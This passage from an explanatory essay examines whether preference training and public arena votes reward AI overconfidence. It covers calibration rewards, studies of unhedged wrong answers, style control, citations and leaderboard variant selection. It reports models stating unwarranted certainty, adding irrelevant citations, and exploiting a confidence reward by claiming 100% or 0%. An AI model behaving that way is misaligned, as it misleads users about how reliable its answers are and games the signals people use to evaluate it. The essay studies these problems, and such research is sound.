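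If the training target causes overconfidence, a better target should reduce it. Where a program can check answers, developers can reward calibration directly. One method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model to state its confidence and subtracts a squared error like the one in Brier's rule:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence of *q* can expect a reward of

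p² − (q − p)²

The model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right, *p*, which earns it *p*² on average. More accurate answers still score higher, so the model has no reason to choose an answer it knows is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.49 on average if it says 70% and 0.40 if it says 100%. If it were rewarded only for being right, it would average 0.70 either way, so judges' preferences or its earlier training could determine how confident it sounds.

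PPO-C lacks this property because its reward rises or falls in proportion to the stated confidence. A model does best by claiming 100% when it expects its answer to score above average and 0% when it expects a score below average. As in the one-question forecasting duel, an honest 70% is never the best choice. PPO-C still cut calibration error a great deal in Leng and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because training stopped well before the model had learned to exploit the reward. The reward also depends on the reward model's score for an answer, so a persuasive wrong answer would still get a higher reward if it sounded certain.

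A reward based on outcomes avoids that problem, but it works only for questions with an answer key. In open conversation, a developer who wants to reward calibration has to rely on judges or a reward model to rate answers, and either may be the source of the bias.

### How often current models flag their wrong answers

Most of these experiments used small models or models from before 2026. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five newer or larger open models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They asked 142 factual questions without mentioning confidence and recorded whether the models hedged.

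Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), and a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. But suppose a reader took one right and one wrong answer at random and guessed that the less certain-sounding one was wrong, tossing a coin when they sounded equally certain. The reader would be correct only 56% of the time.

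Only 2.1% of the models' wrong answers expressed certainty with words like "definitely", and most of the rest were plain statements. This fits the audits in which reward models penalised doubt but did not reward expressions of certainty. Users may still take plain statements as certain, as people did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

Half of the prompts were missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of these prompts. Otherwise they guessed what the question was about, and 52% of those answers were wrong. The models hedged in 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, which is not a clear difference. Only 5.7% of answers to the incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated the model's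 assumption.

The complete questions are closer to everyday use, and they show a similar pattern. The models got 39.1% of them wrong, and Sadi and colleagues' figures imply that about 35% of the unhedged answers were wrong. Many of these questions were unusually hard, though. Some came from a test designed to trip models up, and 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. On ordinary trivia questions the error rate was 18.4%, so an unhedged answer was much more likely to be right.

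The study also included no proprietary models, which many people use, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The "unhedged" category included answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely", so it overstates how many answers gave no sign of doubt. Two of the researchers scored the answers and later had to relabel 247 replies that asked for clarification or declined to answer, most of which they had counted as wrong.

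Sadi and colleagues also tested only finished models, not the versions from before preference training, so their results can't show whether that training removed hedges or whether the models never used many.

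## Votes and rankings on public arenas

Most of the experiments so far used small models, hired judges or simulated judges. Arena votes come from people who asked their own questions and compared widely used models. But voters don't explain their choices, and nobody holds the content of the two answers fixed, so researchers have to infer what voters preferred from what the winning answers had in common.

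### How style control works

In 2024, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked surprisingly low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked how much of this came from length and formatting. They added both to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + ...)))

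Each *d* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and γ is that feature's weight. Fitting the formula estimates the models' scores and the weights together. The differences are relative, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more in an answer of 40 tokens than in one of 520.

Suppose the weight on length is 0.25 and *d* is measured in standard deviations. If two models are otherwise equal but one writes answers that are one standard deviation longer, that model wins 56% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would put it 43 points ahead, while style control would put the two level. When Li and colleagues made the adjustment, length had by far the largest weight. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

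These weights are associations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. If voters prefer the answer because it is right, the formula still attributes part of that preference to length, and style control then lowers the model's score for reasoning well.

The same problem would arise with confidence. An arena could easily add the number of hedges to the formula, but Zhou and colleagues found that hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones, so the weight on hedges would reflect both voters' dislike of doubt and their dislike of mistakes. No arena seems to have tried this. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control in 2025, but only to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

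### Bold text and varied vocabulary on a French arena

The most detailed study of style and votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses data from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The researchers analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner and ranked the 116 models that had enough votes. They measured only the text on screen when the visitor voted. Besides formatting and length, they looked at readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, defined as the share of different words in each 50-word stretch.

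The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The first column covers each formatting feature alone, the second includes all five together, and the third adds length and language. All three control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
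| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

An 11.0% rise in the odds increases the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%, and a 16.8% rise increases it to 53.9%. These advantages are small, but they can have a larger effect on rank when the gaps between models are narrow.

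The weights for formatting shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have headings, lists and bold text together, so the weight for a feature considered alone includes the effects of the others. Lists lose nearly all of their apparent advantage. Bold text and varied vocabulary held up best when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the analysis, but even these effects may not be due to style. An answer can have a varied vocabulary because it is specific, and voters may like specific answers.

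Adjusting for everything in the table's last column, along with readability and sentence structure, moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard makes a narrower adjustment for length and formatting. In July 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

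Those moves look like corrections to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model. For a fairer test, Zilinskas and colleagues compared each ranking with benchmarks that don't use votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, across 38 models. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. In seven such comparisons, the formatting adjustment never brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks, and the full adjustment did so once. The study therefore gives no sign that adjusted rankings track capability better, but all of these differences are small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that they track it worse either.

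Removing the effect of style should have helped if style were purely a bias. It didn't, so style control may remove some quality, though benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people want from a chatbot.

In the full analysis, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when visitors voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. We would expect this difference if voters rely on presentation until they can judge the content. However, visitors choose whether to keep talking, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

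The results by subject are too uneven to support the prediction that style matters most where answers are hard to check. In an analysis of formatting alone, the association with bold text was strongest for politics (+63.7%), law (+43.9%) and health (+36.0%), where most visitors can't easily check an answer. But it was +28.1% for coding, where they often can, and only +16.9% for business and finance. The estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise.

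### Longer answers and irrelevant citations

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to training on arena votes. Ten leading AI models worked as autonomous agents, each turning the same base model into a chatbot. People at a conference and online then compared the chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own version.

The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes on answers of different lengths. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as its rival, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some answers were so short that visitors may have found them incomplete. A fifth of the lowest-rated chatbot's answers had fewer than 150 characters.

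Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. In style-adjusted ratings, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to NVIDIA's version. The lowest-rated chatbot, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the gap narrowed from 207 points to 35. But another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its place at the top while its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305.

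The chatbots' gains in votes were not clearly related to their gains on benchmarks. The agents could use other training data, and no agent was given the extra three days without the votes, so the experiment can't show how much the votes contributed.

Huang and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but one of their benchmarks, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. Before the agents saw any votes, the other ten chatbots all beat NVIDIA's version on this test, even though visitors rated NVIDIA's version highest when ratings weren't adjusted for style. A contest that favoured guessing might produce this result. But this is only one model, and it did better than the other ten on most of the remaining benchmarks, so visitors had good reasons to prefer it.

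The study also shows that the weights on individual features can be unstable. Arena's published weight for length in 2024 was 0.25. Huang and colleagues estimated 0.17 from their first round of votes and 0.39 from the second. The weight for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The votes were few and the answers had changed, which is a reason to be cautious about any one weight.

Citations are more closely related to confidence than length is, because they suggest that an answer has evidence behind it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web, and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, an AI system checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Citations that supported the claim were positively associated with votes (a weight of 0.29), and so were irrelevant ones (0.27).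 Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with votes.

An irrelevant citation, much like unwarranted confidence, makes an answer look better supported than it is. Visitors seem not to have distinguished relevant citations from irrelevant ones, which would have required opening the links. As with length, though, answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their results only as correlations.

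### Confident statements on Chatbot Arena

Only one of these studies measured confidence directly. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, all from June to August 2024. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked at each pair of answers and judged which one showed more of each of 40 traits, such as "makes more confident statements". It could also choose both or neither. Findeis and colleagues compared these choices with visitors' votes using a measure they call strength:

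strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the visitor voted for one answer and the AI model judged one answer to have more of the trait. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the visitor voted for the answer with more of the trait. If votes were unrelated to the trait, agreement would be 50% and strength would be zero.

| The answer ... | Strength |
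|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| acknowledges its limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |

A strength of 0.10 means that, in every 100 pairs, visitors chose the more confident answer about 10 more times than the less confident one. For example, if the AI model detected a difference in confidence in 50 of those pairs, the more confident answer won 30 times and lost 20.

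The smaller figure for uncertainty may hide a stronger reaction. Most answers contain no admission of doubt, so few pairs can differ on this trait, and low relevance pulls strength towards zero. If only 10% of pairs differed, a strength of −0.05 would mean that the answer admitting more uncertainty won 25% of the time. Strength measures how much a trait mattered across the whole arena, so it can't show how much a hedge lowers an individual answer's chance of winning.

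Findeis and colleagues found similar preferences for confidence, length and correctness in PRISM, a separate collection of about 8,000 conversations that focuses on controversial topics.

Confident answers tended to win, by about as much as correct ones. But these figures can't separate warranted from unwarranted confidence. The AI model often judged the same answer to be both more confident and more correct, and both traits also correlated with length and formatting. Visitors could have been choosing correct answers that happened to sound confident, or long answers that happened to be both. A fair test would compare equally accurate answers.

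The labels are also not very reliable for confidence and factual correctness, the two traits that matter most here. To check them, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. When both thought the answers differed in confidence, they agreed on which was more confident only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The AI model matched their combined labels on confidence 84% of the time, but those labels left out the pairs on which the two researchers disagreed. On factual correctness, the model matched the combined labels only 64% of the time, although the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. The true association between votes and correctness could therefore be quite different from 0.11.

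The results also depend on which AI model does the labelling. In a separate comparison of chatbots, Findeis and colleagues repeated Gemini's labelling with a Claude model. Gemini rated Google's own models as more confident, relative to OpenAI's, than Claude did. The difference was 0.39 on the strength scale, one of the largest for any trait.

### Are popular models less truthful?

Some critics make the stronger claim that arena voters reward falsehood. Surge AI, a company that sells rival evaluation services, re-graded 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter chose an answer containing the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is almost twice as large. The losing answer was correct on this point, and Surge AI thinks the incorrect one won because it looked more confident.

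The example illustrates the problem well, but the 52% is hard to interpret because Surge AI doesn't say how it chose the votes, who graded them or how it treated ties. If every vote had been a choice between a better and a worse answer, visitors would have picked the better one slightly less than half the time. Miroyan and colleagues ran a similar check on 100 of their votes, and three experts agreed with visitors 68% of the time, excluding ties. That check was also small, and it covered models that search the web, but it suggests that votes contain a fair amount of information about which answer is better.

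Arena has since checked facts on a far larger scale. By July 2026 it had launched an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. An AI system splits each answer into separate claims, discards any that can't be verified online, and searches the web to estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win. Arena then fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to both the votes and the factual comparisons, with a default weight of 25% on the factual ones.

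Arena checked more than 2 million claims, about 1.3 million of them from Text Arena, its main arena for ordinary chat. Of the Text Arena claims, 87% were true. Answers contained five claims on average, so if errors fell at random, about half of all five-claim answers would include at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would leave more answers free of them. Arena warns in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* that its checking is more pedantic than most people would be.

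Across models, popularity with voters had a weak positive correlation with factual accuracy. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that arenas mainly select for falsehood, because that should produce a negative correlation.

Arena also reports that most of the top-voted models score lower as the weight on factual accuracy rises. Anthropic's and Google's models fell or stayed level, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's rose or stayed level, and a few others, including Meta's muse-spark-1.1, fell sharply. This overall decline would occur even if voters didn't reward errors. If the correlation between votes and accuracy were 0.3, for example, a model two standard deviations above average in votes would typically be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in accuracy. Its combined score would fall as accuracy gained weight, even though it was more accurate than most of its rivals.

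A weak positive correlation between accuracy and popularity doesn't rule out that voters reward overconfidence. More capable models probably know more and also write better answers, which should by itself produce a strong correlation. The correlation may be weaker because voters care about things other than facts, or because they reward claims they can't check. Arena's trends over time fit either explanation. Nearly every developer's models have become more popular, but only OpenAI's have become steadily more accurate.

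More importantly, Arena's audit records whether claims are true but not how sure the model sounded. If two models each got 87% of their claims right, but one flagged most of its doubtful claims and the other flagged none, the audit would rate them the same unless the flags changed which claims the system extracted.

#### How the factual ranking treats "I don't know"

The ranking does change the incentive to guess. When only one answer makes checkable claims, the result is a tie if those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer if they are false. When neither makes any, the factual comparison doesn't count. A model therefore never loses a factual comparison by abstaining. Arena relies on the votes to penalise models that say too little, since an answer with no claims has no factual errors but is often useless.

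Suppose two models are asked for a single fact and compared only on factual accuracy. A model that abstains ties with a rival that answers correctly and beats one that answers wrongly. A correct guess does no better, and a wrong guess loses to a correct answer and ties with a wrong one. Guessing is therefore never worthwhile here, whereas it always is in the accuracy exams that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

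The votes favor guessing and have three times the weight of the factual results. Suppose a model's guess would be right 40% of the time. It loses half a factual win whenever the guess is wrong, or 0.3 wins on average. With a 25% weight on facts and 75% on votes, guessing still raises its combined score if it increases the model's chance of winning the vote by more than about 10 percentage points. That is easy to achieve if most visitors want some answer. Arena's default setting weakens the reward for guessing but probably doesn't remove it, and visitors see the factual ranking only if they switch it on.

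### Choosing the variant that voters prefer

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but users who tried the public model were puzzled by how ordinary it seemed. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

Findeis and colleagues later compared the two versions on the same prompts. The arena version was more verbose in nearly every pair (strength 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96), and had a more enthusiastic tone (0.95). The strength for acknowledging limits or uncertainty was only −0.03, although, as before, low relevance could hide a larger difference in the few answers where doubt came up. Still, the obvious changes when a developer tailored a model to an arena were in length and enthusiasm, and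 there is little sign that the model stopped admitting doubt.

Meta tested other versions besides Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the main arena leading up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the image arena. They argued that developers gain an unfair advantage by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

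In an arena test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error and that every developer may test variants in private. It also said that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

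The two estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. Arena's 11 points are luck, which fresh votes remove. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the variants also differed in how much voters actually liked them, and fresh votes would confirm that part of the gain. Arena regards that part as a benefit and, according to The Decoder, called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences.

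Testing helps developers find the better model if voters prefer it, but if voters also prefer unwarranted confidence, testing helps developers find models that show it. Singh and colleagues' dispute with Arena was mostly about luck and fairness, which have little to do with whether arenas favour overconfidence.

Luck may also matter less when variants are closely related. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to be convincing when the developer may have picked the best of several variants. Under their assumptions, 27 related variants increase the required lead about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. They mainly considered test-based leaderboards, where related models tend to miss the same questions. In an arena, each variant meets different voters and prompts, so luck probably differs more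 from one variant to the next.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on arena conversations. They kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tests showed little benefit. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result may not hold for human votes. The result still suggests that a model can learn to win this kind of comparison without becoming much better at other things. Singh and colleagues didn't examine whether the model learned to answer more confidently.

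### The missing comparison with calibration

None of these studies compares a model's arena rank with its calibration. Researchers could do so by asking every listed model the same questions, recording its confidence in each answer, and checking whether higher-ranked models have a wider gap between confidence and accuracy. They would need to compare models of similar accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident. Otherwise, a ranking that rewarded both knowledge and bluster could appear to reward good calibration.

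Much of the data needed to study single votes already exists. Arena has checked the claims in about 130,000 Text Arena comparisons, and Findeis and colleagues have an imperfect method for labelling which answer is more confident. Combining the two would show whether the more confident answer still wins when both answers are equally accurate, and when both are wrong. It could also test the prediction that, where voters catch errors, bold answers help models that are well behind and hurt those well ahead.

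Even then, confident answers might differ from hedged ones in other ways that voters notice. An arena could settle this by randomly adding "I'm not sure, but" to some answers, or removing it, and changing nothing else. In 2024, Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such trials. A trial of hedging would be just as simple to set up, but the arena would have to decide whether it is acceptable to alter the confidence stated in the answers it shows visitors.
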